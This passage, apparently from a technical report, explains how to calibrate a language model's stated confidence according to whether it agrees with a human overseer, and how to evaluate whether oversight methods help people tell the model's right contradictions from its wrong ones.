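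For small groups, Manggala and colleagues first fit a curve from confidence to the chance of being right. Each group has its own intercept and slope, but the fit pulls these towards values shared by all groups when a group has little data. They then bin the fitted values. They tested the method on exam questions that Mistral, an open language model, answered with its confidence stated in words. The calibration error averaged across groups was 0.639 before any correction, 0.258 after Platt scaling, 0.197 after separate binning and 0.149 with the shared fit. Part of this advantage comes from the test's use of the same groups that the method corrects and Platt scaling ignores. If the groups are agreements and contradictions, the method corrects each separately, which SyRoUP, the correction for user suggestions, does not do.

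### Binning and alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use the same kind of binning to achieve alignment between the model's confidence and the person's. By their theorem, a calibration error of at most α/2 at each level of the person's confidence is small enough to keep alignment violations within α. A person has only one level of confidence on each case, so the groups don't overlap and one set of bins per level is enough. The number of calibration cases this takes grows in proportion to

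[K ÷ (α²λγ)] × log[K ÷ (λξ)],

where K is the number of confidence levels, 1/λ is the number of bins at each level, γ is the share of cases at the rarest level, and ξ is the permitted chance of failure. Leaving aside the logarithm, halving the permitted error takes four times as many cases, and halving the share of the rarest level takes twice as many. The formula gives only this rate of growth, so a developer can't use it to work out how many cases a particular application needs.

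In return, alignment provides a guarantee about decisions. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model is aligned to within α, then some decision rule that leans further towards "yes" as either confidence rises will come within 2.5α of the best possible decisions. At an α of 0.04, this allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points of accuracy, so the guarantee is weak unless the alignment is very close. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suspect that an algorithm designed for alignment alone would need less data than one that calibrates every level.

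### Overlapping groups

Separate bins become impractical when the developer wants calibration by belief, topic and difficulty together. Two belief categories (agreement and contradiction), ten topics and five levels of difficulty make 100 combinations, so a calibration set of 1,000 cases averages ten per combination, even before dividing them by confidence. The developer could instead calibrate on each of the 17 groups (two for belief, ten for topic and five for difficulty). But every case then belongs to three groups, so correcting one group can make calibration worse in another.

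Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to deal with overlapping groups. They were concerned with discrimination. A lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan may be calibrated for that community as a whole, yet it is unfair to the members who could repay. They therefore asked for calibration on every sufficiently large group that a chosen kind of rule can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes. Their algorithm is a loop:

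1. Find a group and a confidence range in which the gap exceeds the tolerance.
2. Shift the predictions there by the size of the gap.
3. Repeat until no such group is left.

Suppose 200 of the thousand questions are about law. The model is right on 40 of the 100 contradictions about law and 140 of the 200 other contradictions. It is right on 80 of the 100 agreements about law and 540 of the 600 other agreements. Contradictions are right 60% of the time, and so are answers about law. Binning by topic alone or by agreement alone would therefore assign 60% confidence to a contradiction about law, which is right only 40% of the time. The next table shows the loop when it always corrects the cell with the largest product of size and squared gap, as in the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe. This correction lowers the Brier score most.

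| Step | Cell corrected | Cases | Old confidence | New confidence | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradictions at 80% | 300 | 80% | 60% | 0.012 |
| 2 | Questions outside law at 80% | 600 | 80% | 90% | 0.006 |
| 3 | Law questions at 60% | 100 | 60% | 40% | 0.004 |
| 4 | Contradictions still at 60% | 200 | 60% | 70% | 0.002 |

The final Brier score is 0.136, compared with 0.143 when the developer corrects for belief alone. The loop reaches the right figure for contradictions about law even though the developer never listed them as a group.

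The loop can miss errors that occur where two groups overlap. Suppose a model's answers either contradict the overseer's belief or agree with it, and concern either law or other subjects, with equal numbers in all four combinations. The model is overconfident by ten points on contradictions about law and agreements about other subjects, and underconfident by ten points on the other two combinations. The errors then cancel within contradictions, agreements, law and other subjects, so the loop stops without correcting anything. To fix this, the developer would have to add contradictions about law to the list of groups.

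The loop must stop because every correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. If the tolerance is ten points and the developer ignores cells with less than 5% of the cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. A model that starts at 0.160 therefore needs at most 320 corrections. For a simpler algorithm that corrects only each group's average, without splitting the group by confidence, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the number of corrections grows no faster than 1 ÷ (α²γ), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the cases.

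The same argument shows that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the procedure always decreases the squared error, though it makes the predictor more complex. The error may not fall on new cases, because the loop uses the results of earlier corrections to pick each cell and so can fit chance patterns in the calibration set. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues addressed this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can affect a result.

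The amount of data the loop needs depends heavily on the error the developer will accept and only slightly on the number of groups. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), an error of ε requires about 1/ε³ cases, so halving the error requires about eight times as many. That requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Computing time is a bigger obstacle to using many groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' general algorithm may have to check every group in each round, and they proved that finding a miscalibrated group quickly can be as hard as a learning theory problem known to be very difficult.

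### Using the overseer's error rates

A developer with very few labelled cases can save data by making an assumption about the overseer's errors. The method of Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, takes the model's probabilities, which it first calibrates overall, and the human's answer. It also needs the human's confusion matrix, which records how often they give each answer for each true answer. Let m(j) be the model's probability for answer j, and φ(i, j) the chance that the human answers i when the truth is j. If the human answers i, the combined probability of answer j is

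φ(i, j) × m(j) ÷ Σₖ [φ(i, k) × m(k)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers k. On a yes/no question with an overseer who is equally accurate on both answers, this is the Bayes' rule calculation for a user who is right with a known probability.

The overseer in the thousand-question example is right 74% of the time. When the model contradicts this overseer at 80% confidence, the formula gives (0.8 × 0.26) ÷ (0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74) = 58.4%. For agreements it gives 91.9%. These are close to the true figures of 60% and 88.6%, but slightly off because the formula assumes that the overseer's errors are unrelated to the model's. This overseer is right on 77.5% of the questions the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Using these two rates in place of the single 74% gives (0.8 × 0.225) ÷ (0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.6), which is exactly 60%. But estimating them requires a set of contradictions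 with known truth, as does separate binning.

The shortcut works much worse for the mirror-image model, which is underconfident when it contradicts an overseer who is right 53% of the time.

| Model and method | Confidence in agreements | Confidence in contradictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident when contradicting, uncorrected | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Overconfident, confusion matrix | 91.9% | 58.4% | 0.144 |
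| Overconfident, separate bins | 88.6% | 60% | 0.143 |
| Underconfident when contradicting, uncorrected | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Underconfident, confusion matrix | 81.9% | 78.0% | 0.164 |
| Underconfident, separate bins | 73.6% | 95% | 0.150 |

For the underconfident model, the formula moves both figures in the wrong direction and gives a worse Brier score than no correction. The formula accounts for the overseer's accuracy but not for this overseer's tendency to be wrong on the same questions as the model.

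Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on image classification and found that people's errors were only weakly related to the classifiers' errors. In one test, people mislabelled 4.62% of the images, a classifier mislabelled 6.10%, and the combination mislabelled 2.85%. As few as ten labelled images were enough for the combination to outperform either alone. The assumption that human and model errors are independent is much less safe for a language model that learned from its overseer's labels, because the two are likely to share mistakes.

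A variant of the method uses no truth labels. It estimates the true answers and the error rates together, from the human's answers and the model's probabilities. This is risky because, if the model and the overseer hold the same misconception, the variant counts their agreement as evidence for the wrong answer.

### Groups for language models

Prompts to a language model don't come with group labels, so Detommaso and colleagues created labels by clustering similar prompts and by having a language model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics. The overseer's belief could be another label, provided the application has access to it when it states the confidence.

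The basic loop overfitted in tests on six question sets with four open models. Its Brier score was worse on all six sets than that of simple scaling, which fits a single curve to all the cases. Detommaso and colleagues then changed three things. The improved loop corrects all the cases above or below a given confidence instead of those in one narrow bin, so each correction uses more data. It fits a curve to those cases instead of shifting them all by the same amount. It also stops when the error on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next group to correct is too small.

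The improved loop lowered the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.004 more than simple scaling on four of the six datasets and tied with it on the other two. On the MMLU exam questions, scaling lowered the score from 0.305 to 0.228, and the improved loop lowered it to 0.225. A single logistic regression with one extra term per group did about as well as the loop, though it guarantees only that each group's average is right. Most of the original error in these models was common to all groups, so scaling could remove it. In the thousand-question example, all of the error depends on the overseer's belief, so scaling removes none of it. A belief-based correction therefore gains more over scaling when the model's errors differ more between agreements and contradictions.

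Groups can also be based on the model's written reasoning. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) used a language model to answer questions about Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. They found large calibration errors that grouping by topic had hidden. Among answers about computer security with a corrected confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence of 76.1% was close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest.

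The next table gives the Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks.

| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one set of bins for all answers) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%. Using both lowered it by 18% to 26% compared with simple binning. These gains are larger than those Detommaso and colleagues found over scaling, although the models, questions and baseline all differ.

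Fedorova and colleagues proved that extra groups can lower the error only if they expose mistakes that the existing groups miss. The overseer's belief meets this condition when it adds information about the truth beyond the model's confidence, which the paired-case test for expert knowledge can check. Fedorova and colleagues didn't group cases by anyone's beliefs, but a developer could extend their method to cases where the model contradicts the overseer by checking whether the model's reasoning addresses the overseer's answer and gives a specific ground for rejecting it. That might separate some of the 180 contradictions where the model is right from the 120 where it is wrong. A correction based on belief alone can't separate them when the model states 80% for all of them.

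The method doesn't require the written reasoning to faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, as long as the reasoning is still statistically related to the model's mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected scores as a training signal, because doing so could weaken that relation by teaching a model to write reasoning that earns high scores.

### When ordinary training is enough

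A separate correction is sometimes unnecessary, because a large enough model trained to minimise squared error may already learn simple group corrections that lower the error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* makes a theoretical case for this.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested the question in about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets of tables, images and text. The models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards. For a fair comparison, the uncorrected models could train on the data that the multicalibration correction would otherwise have used. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated on the groups too. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), ordinary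 calibration methods gave better multicalibration on some tasks than setting data aside for a separate correction.

These results don't transfer directly to overseers' beliefs, because the experiments defined groups by properties of the input, such as having a college education and being over 40. Training on the input can't make up for the overseer's private information, and training on the overseer's own labels may move the model further from the truth. The results are still a good reason to measure the gap in contradictions before using scarce labels to correct it.

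### Limits of recalibration

Binning by belief requires a source of truth independent of the overseer for the cases where the model contradicts the overseer. If the developer used the overseer's own labels as the truth, the corrected model would defer to the overseer completely, regardless of what it had learned about the question.

The correction also applies only to overseers like those in the calibration set. Suppose a developer fits it with the overseer who is right 74% of the time, then gives the model to the one who is right 53% of the time. The model now states 60% confidence when it contradicts the overseer, though it is then right 95% of the time, and 88.6% when it agrees, though it is then right 73.6% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.203, worse than the 0.160 without any correction. The same can happen gradually if the original overseers gain experience or come to share the model's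 views. Changes in the questions matter too. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration set, not prompts designed to defeat it.

Recalibration also leaves the accuracy of the model's answers unchanged because, as Manggala and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the model's weights. On a yes/no question, however, a corrected confidence below 50% amounts to a change of answer. If a model is right in only 40% of some set of cases where it contradicts the overseer, switching to the likelier answer raises accuracy there to 60%, but only by adopting the overseer's answer every time.

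A corrected figure can still prevent bad decisions. If replacing a correct answer with a wrong one does enough harm, an overseer should switch to the model's answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. That overseer would wrongly switch on seeing the model's stated 80%, but would keep their own answer on seeing the corrected 60%. Human trials are needed to test whether people decide better with corrected figures.

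### When the belief is unknown

All these corrections require knowing what the overseer believes when the model states its confidence. It is usually best to ask overseers for their answer before showing them the model's. If that takes too long, an application can display two confidence figures, for example 89% for overseers who already thought the answer was "yes" and 60% for those who thought it was "no". However, overseers who have just seen the model's answer may misremember what they believed before and pick the wrong figure.

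An application can also predict the belief from the question and average the two figures:

confidence = P(agreement) × 88.6% + P(contradiction) × 60%.

If past cases suggest a 90% chance that the overseer will disagree, the result is about 63%. If they suggest 30%, which is the contradiction rate over all thousand questions, the result is the original 80%.

The average is correct only if the predicted belief adds no information about the truth beyond the model's confidence and the overseer's actual belief. This condition can easily fail, because a predictable contradiction may mean that the overseer holds a common misconception the model has avoided, whereas an unexpected one may mean that the overseer noticed something unusual. It is safer to group cases by predicted belief and measure how often the model is right in each group.

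Even then, the confidence is calibrated for the predicted belief, not necessarily the actual one, so predicting the belief helps only as far as the model's input makes it predictable. In the example of two judges with independent clues, nothing in the input indicates the overseer's clue, so the best prediction is a 68% chance of agreement on every question. Averaging over agreement and disagreement gives a confidence of 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, which is 30 points too high whenever the overseer disagrees.

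If the type of overseer is unknown, the application may be able to infer it from a few earlier cases. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) took a similar approach to subjects. They trained a second, smaller model to predict from about 20 questions, without their answers, how the main model's confidence should change for that mix of subjects. On MMLU, this gave Google's PaLM 2-Large an ECE of 0.053, compared with 0.063 for temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single parameter. A correction based on the true accuracy for each mix would have reduced the ECE to 0.009.

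For overseers, the second model could read a person's last 20 answers and predict the correction for people who answer similarly. This would work even if the person were not in the calibration set and nobody knew which of the 20 answers were right. But Li and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 artificial mixes of questions with known answers. Training an equivalent for overseers would require cases from many different people in which the overseer and the model disagreed and the right answer is known.

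## How overseers use the model's confidence

Recalibration changes the figure an overseer sees. Whether decisions improve depends on how the overseer combines that figure with their own belief.

### A single decision

Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat each patient, and "yes" means that the treatment would help. Treating is worth 1 if it helps and −4 if it doesn't, and not treating is worth 0, so treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of "yes" is above 80%. In the thousand-question example, one model was underconfident when it contradicted its overseer. The next table uses that model with 2,000 cases.

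| Model's probability of "yes" | Doctor's belief | Patients | Treatment helps | Value of treating them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | no | 300 | 285 (95%) | +225 |
| 80% | yes | 700 | 515 (73.6%) | −225 |
| 20% | no | 700 | 185 (26.4%) | −1,875 |
| 20% | yes | 300 | 15 (5%) | −1,125 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, and the doctor's belief is also slightly informative, since the treatment helps 53% of the patients the doctor thought it would help and 47% of the others. The best rule is to treat only the 300 patients in the top row. But a doctor who treats patients despite having doubts would surely also treat patients they have no doubts about when the model's confidence is the same. That adds the 700 patients in the second row, which leaves the doctor no better off than if they had treated nobody.

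Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision rule monotone if more confidence in "yes", from the person or the model, never turns a decision to act into a decision not to act. In 2023 they proved that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative, but every monotone rule is worse than the best rule. Two cells are enough to cause this if the model's confidence is the same in both and "yes" is likely enough to justify acting only in the cell where the person is less confident.

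This proves that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. Whether it occurs depends on the stakes. If the loss from a wrong treatment were 1 instead of 4, the doctor should treat everyone to whom the model gives 80%, which is a monotone rule. In the example, the problem arises only if the chance needed to justify treatment lies between 73.6% and 95%, or between 5% and 26.4%.

With perfect alignment, by contrast, some monotone rule is always optimal. The guarantee of a loss of at most 2.5α, for alignment violations up to α, assumed that right decisions were worth 1 and wrong ones 0. For other stakes, the limit per decision is

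α × [(value of acting − value of not acting, when "yes" is right) + 1.5 × (value of not acting − value of acting, when "no" is right)].

For the doctor, the theorem's bound on the loss per patient is α × (1 + 1.5 × 4), or 7α. The largest violation in the table is 0.214, so the bound is about 1.5. The actual loss per patient is 225 ÷ 2,000, or 0.11, so the bound is very loose here.

Even perfect alignment guarantees only that a good monotone rule exists. The model that is overconfident when it contradicts its overseer is perfectly aligned. When it gives 80%, "yes" is right 88.6% of the time if the doctor agrees and 60% if the doctor disagrees. The best rule is to treat only when both favour treatment, which has a net value of 620 − 4 × 80 = 300 over 2,000 patients. A doctor who took 80% as the probability in both cases would not distinguish between the two groups, and treating both would have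 a net value of 0. A conditionally calibrated model would give 88.6% and 60%, so the doctor could compare each figure directly with the 80% required for treatment.

### What happened when people had advice

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of this problem in the 15,063 predictions from their 2023 study. Participants dated paintings, guessed incomes, detected sarcasm and recognised US cities in photographs. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, which depends only on how well confidence ranks the cases.

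Advice improved people's performance on all four tasks, but people with advice outperformed the model alone only on the city task. That task also had the fewest alignment violations, with one pair of cells in the wrong order. This fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. The income task had by far the worst alignment, yet people with advice almost matched the model (79.9% against 80.0%). On the painting task, where alignment was far better, they fell well short of the model (82.0% against 86.7%). This may be partly because people performed much worse than the model without advice (72.7%) and gave its advice too little weight.

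According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the "model" confidence was a noisy average of human annotators' confidence, so it may have reflected more of the participants' misconceptions than the confidence of a model trained on the truth would have. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also cautioned that comparing different tasks can't show that better alignment improves decisions on any one task.

A 2025 trial recruited 703 people for a card game in which participants guess the colour of a card after seeing part of the pile. Of these, 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI, and the rest were split into four groups of about 100. Everyone played 24 rounds for a bonus of 12 pence per point. Three groups received advice from the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards each group saw. For the fourth group, they chose cards the same way as for the worst-aligned group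 but recalibrated the AI's advice for each level of the participants' confidence.

| Cards shown to participants | AI's confidence | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | Original | 0.00693 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | Recalibrated | 0.00236 | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | Original | 0.00065 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
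| Unbiased | Original | 0.00030 | 0.06 | 0.055 |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted how often participants' final guess was the more common colour in the pile. Among participants whose initial guess was wrong, the two better-aligned groups with the original AI chose that colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The odds were more than 100 to 1 that these differences were real.

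Much of that difference may come from the cards rather than from how well people used the advice. Biasing the cards towards the AI's confidence also made the participants' initial guesses more like the AI's, so the advice differed from those guesses less often and could correct fewer wrong ones.

The recalibrated group is a cleaner test, because only the AI's confidence differed. Recalibration cut the expected alignment error by about two thirds and the maximum error by 40%. But it raised the rate of good final guesses by only about 2 points, whether the initial guess was right or wrong. There was strong evidence that recalibration helped people keep a right guess (odds above 100 to 1), but only weak evidence that it helped them correct a wrong one (2.6 to 1). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer bins or more calibration data, since considerable misalignment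 remained.

The impossibility theorem explains little of this trial's results. The researchers calculated the best accuracy any monotone rule could have achieved, and it barely differed between the groups. Participants' actual accuracy differed more, so the worst-aligned group must have fallen short mainly because its members didn't find the good rules available to them.

### When miscalibrated advice helped

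Other experiments suggest that people can benefit from seeing a confidence level that misstates the model's accuracy. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same four kinds of task. They modelled how people respond to advice, and found that participants changed their answer or confidence only about half the time. They then fitted a function that adjusts the displayed confidence to make people's final answers as good as possible. The original advice was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074), and the fitted function made it overconfident.

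For each task, 50 new people each saw either the original or the adjusted advice. The adjusted advice raised final accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

The advice in these experiments was usually more accurate than the person receiving it. On paintings it was right 90% of the time, while earlier participants had been right 64% of the time without advice. If their errors were independent, the advice would have been right in 84% of disagreements, so anything that made people switch more often would have helped. The same exaggeration would lower accuracy if the advice were right in fewer than half of disagreements. That is more likely with experts, whom Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they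 could not discover that the advice was overstated. The researchers acknowledged that their method can mislead users and did not recommend using it in practice.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found that advice that was too cautious improved people's calibration after the AI was gone. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with a model that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the model's answers.

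In a later test without the AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. Its average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The novices had started out far too certain, and those who saw the cautious display seem to have learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were hard. The result therefore doesn't show that people make better decisions while looking at miscalibrated probabilities. The paper also recommends keeping the model's true confidence available and disclosing any adjustment for teaching.

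In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) measured how closely people's decisions followed the displayed probability. In one task, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model reduced its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but hardly changed people's trust or the correlation between their decisions and the predictions.

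The correlation rose when the researchers made the calibrated probabilities more extreme to offset people's tendency to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. Their formula turns 80% into about 94% and 20% into about 13%. But a higher correlation means only that people followed the model more closely, which is an improvement only when the model is reliable. Each version had just 30 to 35 participants, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of calibration. In the rain task, people saw only the forecast and had no belief of their own for it to contradict, so the result is weak evidence about overseers who have already formed a view.

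None of these three studies compared a model calibrated for each belief with one calibrated only on average. In the card game, where both were tested, the model calibrated for each belief did about 2 points better.

### Learning when to trust the model

Overseers who see how their decisions turn out can learn a better rule from experience. Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied how much alignment speeds up this learning by measuring regret, the total amount by which a learner's decisions fall short of those of the best rule.

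Without alignment, a learner has to find out separately what to do for every combination of human and model confidence. If the person has four levels of confidence and the model ten, there are 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, the best rule is to act whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and the threshold depends only on the person's own confidence. The learner then has four thresholds to find, and each outcome helps to judge every possible threshold for that level. After T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B levels of model confidence, the results are:

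regret without alignment: at least proportional to √(H × B × T) in the worst case

regret with perfect alignment: at most proportional to √(H × T × log T).

If we ignore the unknown constants, these differ by a factor of √(B ÷ log T). After 1,000 decisions, the factor is about 1.2 if the model's confidence has ten levels and about 3.8 if it has a hundred. Alignment therefore helps most when the model reports its confidence in fine steps.

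The researchers then ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four prediction tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, except on the income task. They succeeded elsewhere despite imperfect alignment because they need only the weaker form of alignment, within each human belief. The algorithms had perfect memories, so the experiment doesn't show how fast people would learn.

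The theory also assumes that the learner sees the truth after every decision, but a bank that rejects a loan doesn't learn whether the borrower would have repaid it. An overseer who can't judge a model's work may not learn whether the work was correct even after accepting it.

### Exchanging probabilities until they agree

The overseer could also exchange estimates with the model instead of deciding after seeing one figure. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, the model states a probability of "yes", the overseer replies with their own, the model revises its figure, and so on until two successive figures are less than ε apart. Both then receive the correct answer and move on to the next case, which the paper calls a new day.

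Conversation calibration, which conditions each figure on the other party's last one, requires that the figure pₖ stated in round k satisfies

P(Y = 1 | pₖ, pₖ₋₁) = pₖ.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) states the condition in the same way and also requires the opening figure to be calibrated on its own. It does not require anyone to be calibrated given the whole conversation, which would create far too many cells to check.

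For the two judges with independent clues, each right 80% of the time, such a conversation lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.118. Suppose the model opens with 80% for "yes". The overseer should reply with 94.1% if their own clue also points to "yes", and with 50% if it points to "no". The model can infer the overseer's clue from the reply, so it repeats the overseer's figure and the conversation ends.

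The same reasoning explains why conversations must usually end. Take all the days on which one party stated p′ and the other replied with p. If the reply is conversation calibrated, "yes" is right with frequency p on those days, so the average squared errors are

error of the earlier figure = (p′ − p)² + p(1 − p)

error of the reply = p(1 − p).

The reply therefore lowers the squared error by (p′ − p)², which is at least ε² when the two figures differ by at least ε. If the model states 80%, the person replies with 60%, and "yes" is right 60% of the time, the error falls from 0.28 to 0.24.

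As long as the model and the overseer differ by more than ε on more than a share δ of days, each round lowers the average squared error over all days by at least ε²δ. That error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds they must agree to within ε on all but a share δ of days. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. For yes/no questions it is 250, because calibrated opening estimates have an average squared error of at most 0.25.

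These limits are for the worst case, and the two judges needed only three messages. The amount of data needed is a bigger practical obstacle. The paper's algorithm turns any model into one that is approximately conversation calibrated, but the number of days it needs to guarantee agreement grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁶δ³). If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is a billion days multiplied by an unknown constant.

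Older results on agreement assumed much more about the participants. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's current probabilities. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that such people reach approximate agreement within a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ). *Tractable Agreement Protocols* proves the same rate assuming only calibration, which perfectly rational people with correct starting beliefs would have automatically.

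People who find it hard to state probabilities can exchange recommended actions instead. A doctor might reply "order a scan". The conversation ends once each party considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best. A matching calibration condition reduces the maximum number of rounds to 1/(εδ), or 100 in the example.

### Agreement can leave information unused

Two parties can agree without combining what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* gives an example that works like a light controlled by two switches. The light is on if exactly one switch is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The model sees one switch and the overseer sees the other. Each states a 50% chance that the light is on, so they agree at once and both are perfectly conversation calibrated, even though they could determine whether the light is on by combining what they see.

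The paper proves that this can't happen under a weak learning condition. The condition requires that whenever some predictor using both parties' information beats a constant guess, some predictor using only one party's information also beats it, at least slightly. The switches violate this condition because neither is useful alone. If the condition holds and each party's predictions are as accurate as the best simple predictor it could have used in the same situation, then the conversation reaches predictions at least as accurate as the best predictor in a chosen class that uses both parties' information.

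Quick agreement between the model and the overseer is weak evidence that an answer is right if the problem depends on how facts available to the model interact with facts available to the overseer. Checking whether code is safe in a particular company's systems could be such a problem, if the model has information about the code and the overseer knows the systems.

### Do people meet the condition?

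A developer can enforce conversation calibration on the model, whoever it talks to, but not on the person. To meet the condition, the person must take into account all the useful information in the model's last confidence figure.

If people's revised confidence had been conversation calibrated, the model's confidence would have added no information to it, so the revised confidence would have ranked cases at least as well as the model's did. In the 2023 data, people's revised confidence ranked cases worse than the model's on the painting task. Unless that difference is due to chance, at least some participants were not conversation calibrated.

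People are often poorly calibrated even without a model, which is why Nalisnick and colleagues left people's stated confidence out of their theory. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* gives an example, in which novices judged whether cells were blasts and one group then practised with an AI that gave cautious probabilities. Leaving aside a slight bias towards "no", the curve fitted to that group's judgments before practice implies that cells they called 90% likely to be blasts were blasts only about 65% of the time. After practice, the figure was about 77%.

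Replies from an overseer like this can make the estimates in a conversation less accurate. Suppose a model that is right 94% of the time gives "yes" a probability of 94%, and a novice who is right 69% of the time replies with a probability of 10%. If their errors are independent, "yes" is right in about 88% of such cases. Replacing the model's 94% with the novice's 10% therefore raises the average squared error by about 0.60, whereas the agreement theorem relies on every reply lowering it.

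The safest exchange with a poorly calibrated overseer is therefore a short one, in which the overseer states a belief and the model answers with a confidence calibrated for that belief. This correction by belief needs far less data than calibrating for a long conversation. It works best if the overseer then accepts the model's figure, but an overseer who always does so will not notice when the model's calibration begins to fail.

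## Testing scalable oversight methods

An oversight method can raise an overseer's accuracy without helping them notice any of the model's mistakes. In the thousand-question example, the overconfident model contradicts the overseer 300 times and is right in 180 of those cases. An overseer who accepts every contradiction rises from 74% to 80% accuracy, while resolving all 300 correctly would bring them to 92%. On the remaining 8% of questions, the overseer and the model gave the same wrong answer, so choosing between their answers can't help.

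### Deference and discernment

Let k be the share of the model's right contradictions that the overseer accepts, and f the share of its wrong contradictions that the overseer accepts. If the overseer keeps every answer that the model shares, the number of questions they end up getting right is

620 + 180k + 120(1 − f).

The difference k − f measures discernment. It is zero for anyone who treats right and wrong contradictions alike.

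| Overseer | k | f | Discernment | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 74% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 77% |
| Always defers | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |
| Accepts a third of right contradictions and no wrong ones | 33% | 0% | 33 points | 80% |
| Resolves every contradiction correctly | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 92% |

Two of these overseers reach 80% final accuracy. One accepts all 120 of the model's wrong contradictions, while the other accepts none but misses two thirds of the model's corrections. If adopting a wrong answer does more harm than missing a correction, the second overseer is much safer, but final accuracy doesn't show this.

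### An evaluation, step by step

An evaluator can separate deference from discernment, and test conditional calibration at the same time, as follows:

1. Choose questions whose truth can be established independently, and hide that truth from the overseers and the model.
2. Record each overseer's answer and confidence before they see anything from the model.
3. Record the model's answer and confidence without telling it what the overseer believes.
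4. Split the overseers into two groups at random. Show both groups the model's answer and confidence, but give the oversight method to only one.
5. Record each overseer's final answer and confidence.
6. Sort the results by who was right at first, and compare both groups with an overseer who always defers.
7. Within the contradictions, compare confidence with the share of right answers, for the model and for the overseer's final answer.

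The next table shows what step 6 might find for a successful method.

| Who was right at first | Questions | Right if the overseer always defers | Right with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 620 | 620 | 610 |
| Only the model | 180 | 180 | 150 |
| Only the overseer | 120 | 0 | 70 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 840 |

The method scores four points more than deferring. Overseers who use it accept 83% of the model's right contradictions and 42% of its wrong ones, so their discernment is 42 points. But the first row shows that the method also leads overseers to abandon ten right answers that the model shared.

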